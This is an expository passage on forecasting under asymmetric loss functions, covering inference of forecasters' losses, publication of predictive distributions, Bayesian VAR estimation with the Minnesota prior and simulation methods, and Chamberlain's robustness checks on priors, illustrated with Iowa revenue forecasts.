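Under squared-error loss, an error of a given size must reduce utility by the same amount whether the user is rich or poor and whether the forecast is too high or too low, and doubling the error must always quadruple the loss. Granger and Machina describe these restrictions on preferences as severe and not particularly realistic.

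A common defence of squared error is that any smooth loss looks quadratic when errors are small. For the household, small errors do give a loss of approximately (x − y)²/y². This is quadratic in the error, but its coefficient, 1/y², depends on the outcome and is four times as large at $50,000 as at $100,000. In general, if the coefficient is c(y), the best forecast under the approximation is the weighted mean

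x = E[c(y)y] / E[c(y)],

which equals the ordinary mean only in special cases, such as when c(y) is constant. The weighted mean for the household is $60,000, very close to the exact answer of $61,000. Replacing the varying coefficient with a constant takes the forecast back to $75,000. The quadratic approximation is good in this example, and squared error is still a poor loss. Granger and Machina reject the defence as well, and propose a class of "location-dependent" losses in which the cost of an error can vary with the level of the variable.

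Some decisions need a probability rather than a point forecast. Clements describes the choice, analysed by Granger and Hashem Pesaran, of whether to act before a possible bad event, such as whether to grit the roads before a possible frost. If gritting costs one unit and prevents accidents that would cost four, a council should grit when the probability of frost is above one quarter. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting unnecessarily divided by the sum of that cost and the net gain from acting when it is needed, here 1/(1 + 3). If the probability of frost is 40%, the council should grit, but it would not know this from a forecaster who reported only "no frost".

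Chamberlain's investor is in a similar position. If he knew the future returns on both assets, he would put everything into the one with the higher return. So if he acts on a single predicted value for each return, he will never diversify, whatever loss function the forecaster uses. He has to choose the share to put in each asset directly, using the joint distribution of the two returns.

### Inferring a loss from past forecasts

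Granger acknowledged that "real-world cost functions are rarely available". If a client cannot describe a loss function, one option is to infer it from the client's past forecasts. Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann proposed a way to do this in 2005. They assume that the forecaster was minimising expected loss, choose a family of loss functions and estimate how asymmetric the loss must have been.

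With a linear loss, the simplest version of the method is to count how often the outcome falls below the forecast. An optimal forecast is the c₁/(c₁ + c₂) quantile, so the outcome should fall below it in that share of cases. If revenue comes in below the forecast in a quarter of years, the loss from a shortfall appears to be three times the loss from a surplus of the same size. More elaborate versions also check whether the forecaster could have used available information to predict when the shortfalls would occur.

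The three economists applied the method to forecasts of government deficits by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. For some countries, the loss from under-predicting a deficit seemed to be up to three times the loss from over-predicting it. Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023), in *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*, repeated the exercise with data for 1980–2017. With the simplest version of the method, the original study had found significant asymmetry in the IMF's current-year forecasts for four of seven countries, and the new study found it for none. The sample periods differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but the asymmetry is not a stable feature of these forecasts.

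Even a stable estimate would not reveal the loss function. Suppose three forecasters predict a quantity y that is never negative, and their losses from a forecast x are |x − y|, |x² − y²| and |√x − √y|. All three report the median, because squaring non-negative numbers or taking their square roots keeps them in the same order and so leaves half the probability on each side of the same point. No record of forecasts and outcomes can therefore distinguish the three, yet they disagree about which errors are worse. If the outcome is 1, the loss from forecasting 2 is the same as the loss from forecasting 0 for the first forecaster, three times as large for the second and less than half as large for the third.

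Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019) published this criticism of the 2005 method. The estimated asymmetry has its usual meaning only if the loss depends on the error alone, not on the level of the outcome, and applied studies rarely defend that assumption. Monostoriné Grolmusz gives the example of a central bank, for which missing inflation by one point may matter differently when inflation is 3% and when it is 9%.

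The mean has the same problem. For any smooth convex function φ, the loss

L(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

leads to the mean. Its derivative with respect to x is −φ″(x)(y − x), which averages zero when x is the mean. Squared error comes from φ(t) = t². With φ(t) = exp(t), a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.72 if the outcome is 1 and 0.37 if it is −1. A forecaster with this loss considers errors in one direction about twice as bad and still issues unbiased forecasts. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (2015) concludes that trying to identify the shape of the loss is futile, and recommends estimating which summary of the distribution the forecaster reports.

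Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012) are more optimistic in principle. In *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, they prove that a researcher can recover almost any continuous loss function, up to its scale, from forecasts made under sufficiently varied predictive distributions. Variety matters because squared and absolute error give identical forecasts if the distributions are always symmetric. The researcher must also know the forecaster's distributions. The unrecoverable losses form a very small set in a mathematical sense, but they include absolute error and linear losses with unequal slopes. A researcher can distinguish squared error from other losses that lead to the mean, but only because forecasts in this setting must be possible outcomes, and the losses can favour different forecasts when the mean is not a possible outcome.

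Iowa's Revenue Estimating Conference shows why the distributions matter. Lewis and Whiteman note that its official estimates have been close to the institute's 3-to-1 forecasts, though the panel does not explain how it arrives at them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the estimates alone whether the panel is cautious or pessimistic. Its members may share the institute's distribution and consider shortfalls three times as bad as surpluses of the same size. Or they may consider both errors equally bad but have a gloomier distribution, with its median at the institute's lower quartile.

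Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because all the losses that lead to a given quantile produce the same forecast from the same distribution. A forecaster who knows which quantile the client wants can supply it without knowing the exact loss. The exact loss matters when someone wants to know how serious an error is or to compare imperfect forecasts. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters in advance how their errors will be scored or asking them for a specific summary, such as the mean or a quantile. This is simpler than reconstructing a loss afterwards, and it works even for clients who have never made a forecast.

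### Clients who have not stated a loss

Many forecasts are read by people the forecaster will never meet, who have different loss functions or could not write one down. Geweke and Whiteman call these readers "remote clients" and propose giving them the predictive distribution, or a large set of draws from it, so that each can apply their own loss function. Geweke (1994) had already suggested ways to report results that would let these clients calculate the averages they cared about, change the prior and update the results with new data.

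Clients can use published draws with little more than a spreadsheet. Suppose the institute released 10,000 simulated values of next year's revenue growth. A client with a linear loss would sort them and take about the 2,500th smallest for d = 3, or about the 1,000th for d = 9. A client with an unusual loss would look for the forecast with the lowest average loss across the draws. The household in the earlier example could skip the forecast and use the draws to compare the average utility of different spending plans.

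A single point forecast sent to every client cannot do this. Mean growth of 3.0% is consistent with a distribution in which growth below 1% is almost impossible and with one in which it is common. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, reached the same conclusion without Bayesian arguments. He held that forecasts based on conditional means are optimal only in a very limited class of situations, and that econometricians generally need to provide the whole predictive distribution.

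Separate distributions for each year may not be enough either, because they contain no information about how the years are related (*Foundation Model Forecasts*, 2025). Suppose that revenue has a 25% chance of falling below some level in each of the next two years. The chance that it falls below that level in both years is about 6% if the years are independent and 25% if they always turn out alike. A state deciding how large a reserve to hold needs to know this chance. It can estimate it by simulating both years together many times and counting the share of simulations in which both are bad.

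A forecaster who publishes the distribution is still responsible for getting it right. Only the true distribution is best for every client, and an error may affect some clients and not others. If the centre is accurate but the lower tail is too thin, a client with d = 1 will be unaffected, while one with d = 9 will face shortfalls more often than one year in ten.

Clients also have to learn how to use a distribution. When the institute first presented its density forecasts, some Iowa officials were incredulous at the wide range, and one disliked the "inverted umbrellas" around the median path. According to Lewis and Whiteman, others seemed to think the spread allowed them to choose any figure within it. They began to read it as a measure of uncertainty about the state's revenue only after some of their choices had produced larger errors than the institute's mean would have. Lewis and Whiteman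 considered this change perhaps the most important result of publishing densities. The table of ten loss ratios is easier to use, because an official only has to decide roughly how much worse a shortfall would be and read off the figure.

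## Building the predictive distribution and computing the forecast

To choose a forecast, the forecaster first needs a predictive distribution over which to average the loss. Geweke and Whiteman build this distribution by starting with a model of the data and ending with an integral over the model's unknown parameters. The integral usually has no exact formula, so the forecaster approximates it by simulating many possible futures.

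### From the model to the predictive density

The forecaster first needs a model for the observables, which are recorded series such as tax revenue and personal income. Lewis and Whiteman, whose notation closely follows Geweke and Whiteman's, write the model as p(yₜ | Yₜ₋₁, θ), the density of period t's values given the parameters θ and all observations through the previous period, Yₜ₋₁. Multiplying these densities over all T periods gives the density of the whole sample, p(Y_T | θ). With the observed values filled in, this is the likelihood.

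So far the model assigns probabilities to data only for a given value of θ. Adding a prior, p(θ), completes the model by giving a joint distribution for the parameters, past data and future data.

Next the forecaster specifies the vector of interest, ω, which contains the future quantities that the decision depends on. These can differ from the variables in the model. Iowa's panel wants revenue growth for the current and next fiscal years, while the institute's model describes quarterly revenue and income, so ω is a function of revenue in several quarters, some of which are already over when the panel meets in December, the sixth month of the fiscal year. The model gives p(ω | Y_T, θ), the distribution of ω if the parameters were known.

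Bayes's rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, p(θ | Y_T) ∝ p(θ) p(Y_T | θ), where ∝ means "proportional to". The predictive density is then

p(ω | Y_T) = ∫ p(ω | Y_T, θ) p(θ | Y_T) dθ.

The integral is an average over parameter values, weighted by the posterior. The earlier calculation that gave a 50% chance of another weak year used this formula with only two parameter values.

Geweke and Whiteman call the idea behind the predictive distribution the principle of relevant conditioning. Martin and colleagues explain that a forecast reflecting uncertainty about all unknowns conditions primarily on known past events. The distribution p(ω | Y_T) conditions on the data, Y_T, because the forecaster has observed them, but not on the parameters, θ, because they are unknown. A plug-in forecast also conditions on an estimate, θ̂, as though it had been observed. The predictive distribution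 still conditions on the model, which may be wrong, and averaging over several models only partly relaxes that condition.

### What averaging over parameters does

Suppose that revenue growth varies independently from year to year around an unknown long-run average, with a known standard deviation of 2 points, and that growth averaged 3% over the last five years. With a flat prior, which treats every value of the long-run average as equally plausible before seeing the data, the posterior for the average is normal with mean 3 and variance 2²/5, or 0.8. Next year's growth is the long-run average plus a new disturbance with variance 4, so its predictive variance is 4.8 and its standard deviation is 2.19. A plug-in forecast distribution, which sets the average to exactly 3, has a standard deviation of 2.00.

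The table also covers a forecaster who has to estimate the standard deviation from the same five years and whose estimate is also 2. With the usual uninformative prior, the predictive distribution is then a Student t with four degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a normal.

| | Plug-in | Average unknown | Average and standard deviation unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
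| Predictive standard deviation | 2.00 | 2.19 | 3.10 |
| 0.25 quantile | 1.65 | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| 0.10 quantile | 0.44 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
| Chance of growth below 1.65% | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| Chance of growth below 0.44% | 10% | 12% | 15% |

A client with squared-error loss gets the same forecast in every column. A client who accepts a 10% chance of a shortfall and uses the plug-in forecast actually faces a 12% or 15% chance.

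The mistake can add very little to expected loss, though. If a shortfall causes three times the loss of a surplus of equal size and only the average is unknown, the expected loss is 2.785 with the right quantile and 2.790 with the plug-in one. The plug-in forecast did far worse in the earlier example with a strong and a weak economy, where the two parameter values implied very different forecasts.

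Averaging can also move the centre of the distribution when the forecast looks more than one period ahead. Suppose that a fraction *a* of any deviation from normal growth carries over into the next year, that the posterior for *a* is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and that this year's growth is 4 points below normal. Two years ahead, the expected deviation is −4 times the mean of *a*², which is the square of the mean of *a* plus its variance, or 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The averaged forecast is therefore 1.16 points below normal, compared with 1.00 for the plug-in forecast. Three years ahead, the two forecasts are 0.74 and 0.50 points below normal.

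With real data, the effect depends heavily on how many parameters the model has. Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, forecast seven US series, including income, inflation and interest rates, one quarter ahead for each of the 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011. They compared the full predictive distribution with a plug-in version that fixed the parameters at the posterior mode, their most probable value, and scored each by the density it assigned to the actual outcome. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives its equations from a theory of how households and firms behave. A dynamic factor model assumes that a few hidden factors drive many series.

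| Model | Parameters | Share of predictive variance due to unknown parameters | Average gain in density from full averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE | 39 | 2–4% | 18% |
| Dynamic factor | 99 | 4–6% | 32% |
| VAR in growth rates | 231 | 8–10% | 118% |

The gains in the last column are geometric averages per quarter, calculated from the total scores. Full averaging more than doubled the density for the VAR, even though uncertainty about the parameters accounts for only about a tenth of its predictive variance. Amisano and Geweke attribute this to quarters with extreme outcomes. The two distributions have nearly the same centre, but the density of the narrower one falls much faster away from it.

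The plug-in version did slightly better for the VAR and the DSGE model from 1985 to 2007, a calm period, probably because these models assume that the shocks have constant variance. Estimates that included the turbulent 1970s would have made the forecast distributions too wide for the calm years, and parameter uncertainty widened them further. Full averaging accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the variance. Lewis and Whiteman found an advantage for averaging in Iowa too.

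### The VAR under a flat prior

In a VAR, each series depends on past values of all the series:

yₜ = B_D Dₜ + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + B_m yₜ₋ₘ + εₜ, with εₜ ~ N(0, Ψ).

For Iowa, yₜ contains the logarithms of state revenue and of total nonfarm personal income in quarter t. Dₜ contains a constant and seasonal indicators, the B matrices contain the coefficients, and Ψ contains the variances and covariance of the shocks.

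The institute kept the model small because it had little data. When the work began in February 1990, comparable revenue figures went back only to July 1982, about 30 quarters. A research assistant spent a month in the state capital looking for earlier data to splice on but found none that fit. With two lags, a constant and three seasonal indicators, each equation has eight coefficients. The institute later moved to four lags, which raised the number to twelve. Adding series to a VAR increases the number of coefficients quickly, since each new series enters every equation. Amisano and Geweke's seven-variable VAR has 29 coefficients per equation.

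The institute used a flat prior for the coefficients and an equally uninformative one for Ψ. The posterior then has two parts:

Ψ | data ~ inverted Wishart(S, T − k)

b | Ψ, data ~ N(b̂, Ψ ⊗ (X′X)⁻¹).

Here b lists all the coefficients, b̂ is their ordinary least squares estimate, X contains the regressors for all T periods, and k is the number of coefficients per equation. The inverted Wishart is a standard distribution for covariance matrices, and S contains the sums of squares and cross-products of the residuals. The symbol ⊗ means that each element of Ψ multiplies a full copy of (X′X)⁻¹.

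The predictive distribution for one quarter ahead still has a formula, which Karlsson (2012) gives in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*. It is a Student t distribution with T − k degrees of freedom, and uncertainty about the coefficients multiplies the variance by 1 + z′(X′X)⁻¹z, where z contains the regressors for the coming quarter. If the only regressor is a constant and T is 5, this factor is 1 + 1/5 and there are four degrees of freedom, as in the last column of the first table. The factor is larger, and the forecast less certain, when the latest data look unlike the rest of the sample.

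This helps to interpret the slightly heavy lower tail in Iowa's December 2005 forecast for fiscal 2007. By then the sample had about 90 usable quarters, so T − k was close to 80, and a t distribution with that many degrees of freedom is almost normal. The unknown variance therefore explains very little of that tail. Uncertainty about the coefficients could explain more, because its effects compound over the seven quarters of the forecast. The compounding is so complicated that the predictive distribution has no formula beyond one quarter ahead.

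### The Minnesota prior

When a model has many coefficients and few data, least squares fits chance features of the sample as well as lasting patterns. Lewis and Whiteman recall that by the early 1980s forecasters generally accepted that VARs estimated by least squares forecast poorly, and that pulling the estimates towards almost anything else could help. Robert Litterman, then at Minnesota, proposed pulling them towards a random walk, in which the best forecast of a series is its latest value plus any steady drift.

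In this Minnesota prior, the coefficient on a series' own first lag has a prior mean of one, and every other lag coefficient has a prior mean of zero. The prior standard deviation of the coefficient on lag l of series j in the equation for series i is

λ / l^γ₁ if i = j, and λγ₂σ̂ᵢ / (l^γ₁ σ̂ⱼ) if i ≠ j.

The overall tightness λ sets how far coefficients may stray from their prior means. The decay rate γ₁ shrinks coefficients on distant lags more strongly, and the cross-variable weight γ₂ does the same to coefficients on lags of other series. The ratio σ̂ᵢ/σ̂ⱼ, taken from the residuals of least squares regressions, corrects for units, since a coefficient on a series that varies little must be large to matter. Karlsson reports that Litterman's experiments favoured settings of about 0.2 for λ, 0.2 for γ₂ and 1 for γ₁. If revenue and income have equally large residuals, these settings give the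 following prior for the revenue equation.

| Coefficient | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, one quarter ago | 1 | 0.20 |
| Revenue, two quarters ago | 0 | 0.10 |
| Revenue, four quarters ago | 0 | 0.05 |
| Income, one quarter ago | 0 | 0.04 |
| Income, four quarters ago | 0 | 0.01 |

Suppose that least squares gives 0.4 for the coefficient on revenue two quarters ago, with a standard error of 0.2. If we ignore the coefficient's correlation with the others, the posterior mean is an average of the estimate and the prior mean of zero, weighted by their inverse variances of 25 and 100. The result is 0.4 × 25/125, or 0.08. If more data cut the standard error to 0.1, the weights would be equal and the posterior mean would be 0.2.

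Litterman implemented the prior by adding artificial observations to the data. For a coefficient with a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the forecaster adds one row in which the outcome is zero, the regressor for that coefficient equals the residual standard deviation divided by 0.1, and every other regressor is zero. An ordinary regression on the enlarged data set then gives the posterior mean. To reduce computation, Litterman also estimated each equation separately, treated the error variances as known, and forecast with the posterior means of the coefficients. The original Minnesota forecasts were therefore plug-in forecasts, and the prior affected them only by improving the coefficient estimates.

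Karlsson notes two ways to defend the prior. A frequentist can see it as a way to reduce overfitting and so improve forecast accuracy, while a Bayesian can see it as real information about how economic series behave over long periods, which a short sample does not reveal.

### Why the convenient prior does not fit

A prior is conjugate if the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions. For a VAR, the conjugate prior gives Ψ an inverted Wishart distribution and, given Ψ, gives the coefficients a normal distribution with covariance Ψ ⊗ Ω, where the forecaster chooses the matrix Ω. The forecaster can then draw directly from the posterior, as under a flat prior.

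Under this prior, the variance of the coefficient on regressor r in equation i is the product Ψᵢᵢ × Ωᵣᵣ. This product form is a problem because it fixes the ratio of a regressor's prior standard deviation in the revenue equation to the one in the income equation. Ωᵣᵣ cancels, so the ratio is √(Ψ₁₁/Ψ₂₂) for every regressor and has to be the same for lagged revenue as for lagged income.

The Minnesota prior requires these ratios to differ. With the settings in the table, the coefficient on last quarter's revenue has a standard deviation of 0.20 in the revenue equation and 0.04 in the income equation, a ratio of 5. For last quarter's income, the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.20, a ratio of one fifth. The general formulas for the two ratios are σ̂₁/(γ₂σ̂₂) and γ₂σ̂₁/σ̂₂, which are equal only if γ₂ is 1. The conjugate prior therefore rules out the belief that a series' own past is more informative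 than the past of other series. Thomas Rothenberg noticed this restriction in 1963.

Many forecasters accept the restriction. Gustafsson and Villani (2025), in *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs*, describe extra shrinkage on other variables' lags as an intuitive and important setting that researchers often drop for computational reasons. Without the product structure, each draw of the coefficients requires inverting a matrix with a row for every coefficient in the system, instead of one for every coefficient in a single equation. For Amisano and Geweke's VAR, that means 203 rows instead of 29, which takes more than 300 times as much work because the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows. Karlsson suggests that forecasters who keep the conjugate prior choose a smaller λ, as a compromise between a loose prior on own lags and a tight one on the others.

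### Simulating the future

With a flat or conjugate prior, the forecaster can compute the forecast as follows.

1. Draw a covariance matrix Ψ from its posterior.
2. Draw the coefficients from their normal posterior, given that Ψ.
3. Draw a set of shocks for every future quarter from N(0, Ψ).
4. Calculate the first future quarter from the VAR equation and the observed data. Use the result as a lag when calculating the second, and continue to the last quarter needed.
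5. Convert the simulated quarters into ω, store it, and discard the parameters.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 until there are R draws of ω.
7. Report the number x with the lowest average loss over the draws, (1/R) Σⱼ L(x, ωⱼ).

Suppose annual growth equals a constant plus a multiple of last year's growth plus a shock, and growth this year is 2%. If the first draw gives a constant of 1.6, a multiple of 0.5, and shocks of −1.0 and 0.6, growth is 1.6 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.6% next year and 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.0% the year after. The second draw might give a constant of 2.1, a multiple of 0.3, and shocks of 0.9 and −1.2, so growth is 3.6% and then 2.0%. Each path uses one set of parameters throughout. Drawing new parameters every year would let errors in the constant cancel out along the path, which would make the distant future look too certain.

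Discarding the parameters in step 5 is enough to carry out the integral, because the draws of ω come from many parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability, which is the weighted average in the formula. This scheme is still standard. For example, *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026) describes software that forecasts by sampling from the predictive density one period at a time.

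Step 7 works for any loss function that a computer can evaluate, but it can return a forecast even when no best forecast exists. Under linex loss, the expected loss involves the mean of exp(aω), which is infinite when ω has a Student t distribution. Every forecast then has infinite expected loss. The average over R draws is always finite, so the program still reports a forecast, which drifts towards the extreme tail as R grows. Forecasters who use linex loss should check whether the forecast settles down as R grows, or cap the loss.

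### Simulation error

The draws are a random sample, so a second run gives a slightly different forecast. For a mean, the standard error is the predictive standard deviation divided by √R. For the q quantile, Karlsson gives the large-sample standard error as

√(q(1 − q)/R) / f,

where f is the predictive density at that quantile. The density is low in the tails, so tail quantiles are less precise. The table applies the formulas to a normal predictive distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

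| Summary | Standard error with 1,000 draws | Standard error with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 quantile | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 quantile | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 quantile | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For a client with a 9-to-1 loss ratio, a forecast computed from 1,000 draws has a simulation error of about 0.08 points, or $7 million on Iowa's revenue estimate for fiscal 2027. That is nearly as large as the 0.1-point differences between the institute's forecasts for d = 8, 9 and 10.

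A forecaster who does not know f can use the sorted draws instead. Out of 10,000 draws, the number below the true 0.10 quantile is binomial with mean 1,000 and standard deviation 30, so the true quantile lies between the 941st and 1,059th smallest draws with about 95% probability.

The forecaster can also reduce the error without more draws by calculating, for each parameter draw, the exact probability that the outcome falls below x, and averaging these probabilities, instead of drawing one outcome each time. The remaining error then comes only from the parameter draws. In the example with five observations and an unknown average, this cuts the sampling variance of the estimated probability at the 0.25 quantile to about a tenth, the same reduction as taking about ten times as many draws. The method is easiest to use one period ahead, where the distribution given the parameters is normal.

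### Importance sampling

If the forecaster keeps the Minnesota prior as Litterman described it, the posterior is the flat-prior posterior multiplied by the Minnesota density, and a computer can't draw from it directly. Lewis and Whiteman use importance sampling instead. They draw parameters from the flat-prior posterior and weight each draw by its Minnesota density. Weighted averages over the draws then approximate averages under the posterior with the Minnesota prior. To find a quantile, the forecaster sorts the simulated outcomes and adds up their weights until they reach the required share of the total.

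The method works badly if a few draws have nearly all the weight. In *Challenges and Opportunities for 21st Century Bayesian Econometricians*, van Dijk (2023) recalls having this problem in 1974, when he and Teun Kloek were drawing parameters from the prior and weighting them by the likelihood. After a question at a seminar, he tried a uniform prior and found that 99% of the draws had negligible weight. The solution, which he found in a library book, was to draw from a density that resembles the posterior and correct for the difference with weights.

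The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of how much uneven weights reduce the number of useful draws. If 100 out of 10,000 draws share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 100, and only about ten of those draws lie below the 0.10 quantile. Lewis and Whiteman use a related measure, Geweke's relative numerical efficiency, which gives the effective sample as a fraction of the draws.

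The effective sample can shrink quickly. As a simplified case, suppose that the coefficients are independent and their estimates equal the prior means. If each coefficient's prior standard deviation equals its standard error, the 16 lag coefficients of the Iowa model leave an effective sample of about 10% of the draws. If the prior is half as wide, they leave 0.03%, or about three draws in 10,000. Disagreement between prior and data shrinks the effective sample further. For the single coefficient with an estimate of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.2, a prior of 0 ± 0.1 leaves 14%.

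### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods avoid the weights by producing a chain of draws, each depending on the one before, whose long-run distribution is the posterior. The Gibbs sampler is the usual version for VARs. Even under the full Minnesota prior, the coefficients have a normal distribution given Ψ, and Ψ has an inverted Wishart distribution given the coefficients. The forecaster therefore starts from a guess of the coefficients, draws Ψ given the coefficients, draws new coefficients given Ψ, and repeats. After each round, the forecaster simulates one future using steps 3 to 5 of the earlier procedure.

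The early draws still reflect the starting guess, so the forecaster discards them as "burn-in". There is no exact rule for how many to discard, but Karlsson reports that a few hundred may be enough for these models if the posterior has a single peak. If the prior and the data disagree strongly, the posterior can have two peaks, and a chain may stay near one of them for a long time without any sign of a problem. He warns that careless use of these methods can produce completely misleading results. But in comparisons published in 1997, Karlsson and Rao Kadiyala found the Gibbs sampler more efficient than importance sampling, especially in larger models.

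Successive draws in a chain resemble each other, so they contain less information than independent ones. If the correlation between draws of a parameter is 0.9 at one step, 0.81 at two steps and so on, the variance of their average is 19 times as large as with independent draws, and 10,000 draws estimate the mean as precisely as about 530 independent ones. The forecast is less affected because every simulated path has fresh shocks. If parameter uncertainty accounts for a tenth of the predictive variance, as in Amisano and Geweke's VAR, and the parameters' effect on the forecast is correlated in this way, 10,000 paths estimate the predictive mean as precisely as about 3,600 independent ones.

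### Newer methods and what they give up

As computers have become more powerful, forecasters have moved to larger models. They now often use a dozen or more series and let the variance of the shocks change over time, an assumption called stochastic volatility. This deals with the calm period that caused problems for Amisano and Geweke's models, but it adds an unobserved variance for every series in every period.

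A simple Gibbs sampler for such a model needs work proportional to TK⁶, where K is the number of series. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino reduced this to TK⁴ in 2019 by treating the equations one at a time, a 225-fold reduction for 15 series, and published a correction to the algorithm in 2022. Chopin, Fulop and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models*, also need work proportional to TK⁴ but rewrite the model so that the draws are less correlated. With 15 monthly US series and nine lags (2,040 coefficients), they obtained about 14 times as many effective draws of the coefficients per second as the corrected algorithm, and 3.4 times as many of the volatilities. Their method loses no accuracy and removes an approximation that earlier samplers used for the volatilities.

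Sequential Monte Carlo also reduces computation. Ordinary MCMC starts again whenever a new observation arrives. A sequential method keeps a large set of parameter draws, called particles, and multiplies the weight of each by the density it gives to the new observation. One pass through the data then provides a predictive density for every date. The weight gradually collects on a few particles, so the program has to refresh the set with some MCMC steps that use all the data so far. With four simulated series and 7,500 particles, Chopin and colleagues needed a refresh about every five periods. The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows, so they used only six series in their real application.

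Variational methods approximate the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, which they find by optimisation instead of simulation. Gustafsson and Villani apply a variational method to a VAR in which the forecaster states a prior for the long-run average of each series. This prior suits forecasters who have a view about normal growth but not about the coefficient on the third lag of income. Re-estimating a seven-variable model on 188 successively longer samples took 226 seconds with their method and more than 40,000 seconds with the Gibbs sampler.

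The variational method assumes that the long-run averages, the lag coefficients and the shock covariances are independent in the posterior. With the informative priors that forecasters normally use, Gustafsson and Villani could not distinguish its forecasts from those of the Gibbs sampler. With a weak prior and very persistent series, the method badly understated the uncertainty about the long-run averages, and at long horizons it also understated the uncertainty of the forecasts. Running the program for longer does not help, because a variational method converges to an approximation of the posterior. Martin and colleagues reserve the word "exact" for methods such as MCMC whose error shrinks towards zero as the draws accumulate.

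The approximations are improving. The one in *Fast and Accurate Variational Inference for Large Bayesian VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2022) covers the whole range of possible volatilities instead of the neighbourhood of a single point, and was more accurate than earlier versions in simulations. *Monitoring multicountry macroeconomic risk* (2023) recommends variational methods for large forecasting exercises and other tasks where precise inference matters less, while warning that the estimated posterior variance may be biased. That advice suits a client who wants the mean, but it is riskier for a budget office with a 9-to-1 loss ratio, because any error in the lower tail shifts its forecast by the same amount.

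The speed matters more the more often the forecaster has to estimate the model. In Gustafsson and Villani's comparison, the Gibbs sampler took about three and a half minutes per sample, which is no burden for an institute that forecasts once a quarter. The time saved matters to a researcher who re-estimates the model at hundreds of past dates to see how it would have performed.

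## Testing whether a prior can be trusted

Two forecasters with the same model, data and loss function will report different numbers if their priors differ, so a critic can object that the forecast rests on an arbitrary choice. Chamberlain responds by measuring how much that choice could increase expected loss, comparing the forecasts from a convenient prior with the best possible ones under every plausible belief. If the increase is always small, the choice of prior hardly matters for the decision.

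### Measuring the cost of a wrong prior

Let S be the set of plausible joint distributions Q of the data and the outcome. Chamberlain defines two standards for a decision rule d. It is posterior robust at the observed data z if, for every Q in S,

E_Q[L(d(z), W) | z] − min_x E_Q[L(x, W) | z] < ε,

where ε is a small number that the forecaster chooses. Whichever member of S is right, the forecast d(z) then has an expected loss within ε of the lowest possible, given the data actually seen. The rule is risk robust if the same holds on average over data sets, so that for every Q in S

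r(Q, d) − min_d′ r(Q, d′) < ε.

The left side is the rule's regret under Q. A minimax regret rule has the smallest possible maximum regret over S. Chamberlain calls that maximum the minimax bound, and no rule is risk robust for an ε below it.

Suppose again that the budget office considers errors in both directions equally bad, but that it can now say only that the probability of a strong economy is between 0.1 and 0.9, rather than one half. Repeating last year's figure is the best rule for every prior probability from 0.2 to 0.7. Outside that range, its regret is positive.

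| Prior probability of a strong economy | Best rule | Risk of the best rule | Risk of "repeat last year" | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Always 0 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | Repeat last year | 1.48 | 1.48 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Always 4 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.32 |

"Repeat last year" is therefore risk robust for any ε above 0.32. The office can lower the largest regret slightly, to the minimax bound of 0.30, by forecasting 4% after a good year and 0.25% after a bad one.

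Now suppose that last year's growth was 0%. Under the prior of 0.9, the probability of 4% growth next year is still 0.66, so a forecast of 0% has an expected loss of 2.64 and a forecast of 4% has one of 1.36. The regret given this observation is 1.28, four times the average of 0.32. The average is low only because someone with that prior expects a bad year a quarter of the time, so it offers little reassurance to an office that has just had one.

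Chamberlain calls this failure to condition on the observation the basic limitation of a frequentist criterion. A rule that is posterior robust for every possible data set is also risk robust, but the example shows that a risk robust rule need not be posterior robust for every data set. He proposes risk robustness for cases where S is so varied that no rule is posterior robust and the decision maker does not want to spend the effort to narrow S down.

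One could instead treat further thought as a way of getting information and calculate whether the benefit justifies the effort. Chamberlain points out that this calculation, which has to cover everything the decision maker might conclude, may itself take too much effort. He also cites Savage's view that the case for a minimax rule depends on the bound on regret being quite small. The forecaster therefore has to work out the regret in each application.

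### A prior in two stages

In Chamberlain's earnings application, let yᵢₜ be the logarithm of worker i's earnings in year t. The model is

yᵢₜ = γyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + αᵢ + uᵢₜ,

where γ is the persistence parameter, the share of last year's log earnings that carries over, αᵢ is a lasting characteristic of the worker, and uᵢₜ is a normal disturbance with variance σ². With 100 workers there are 102 parameters, and nobody has an opinion about each of the 100 effects.

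A nested prior, also called a hierarchical prior, deals with this in two stages. The first stage treats the effects as draws from a common normal distribution, whose mean depends on the worker's initial earnings and whose variance is λσ². This expresses exchangeability, the judgement that workers with the same initial earnings are interchangeable until the data distinguish them. The second stage is a prior for the five remaining parameters. Chamberlain makes this stage deliberately rough, with a uniform density for γ, log σ², λ and the two parameters that determine the mean.

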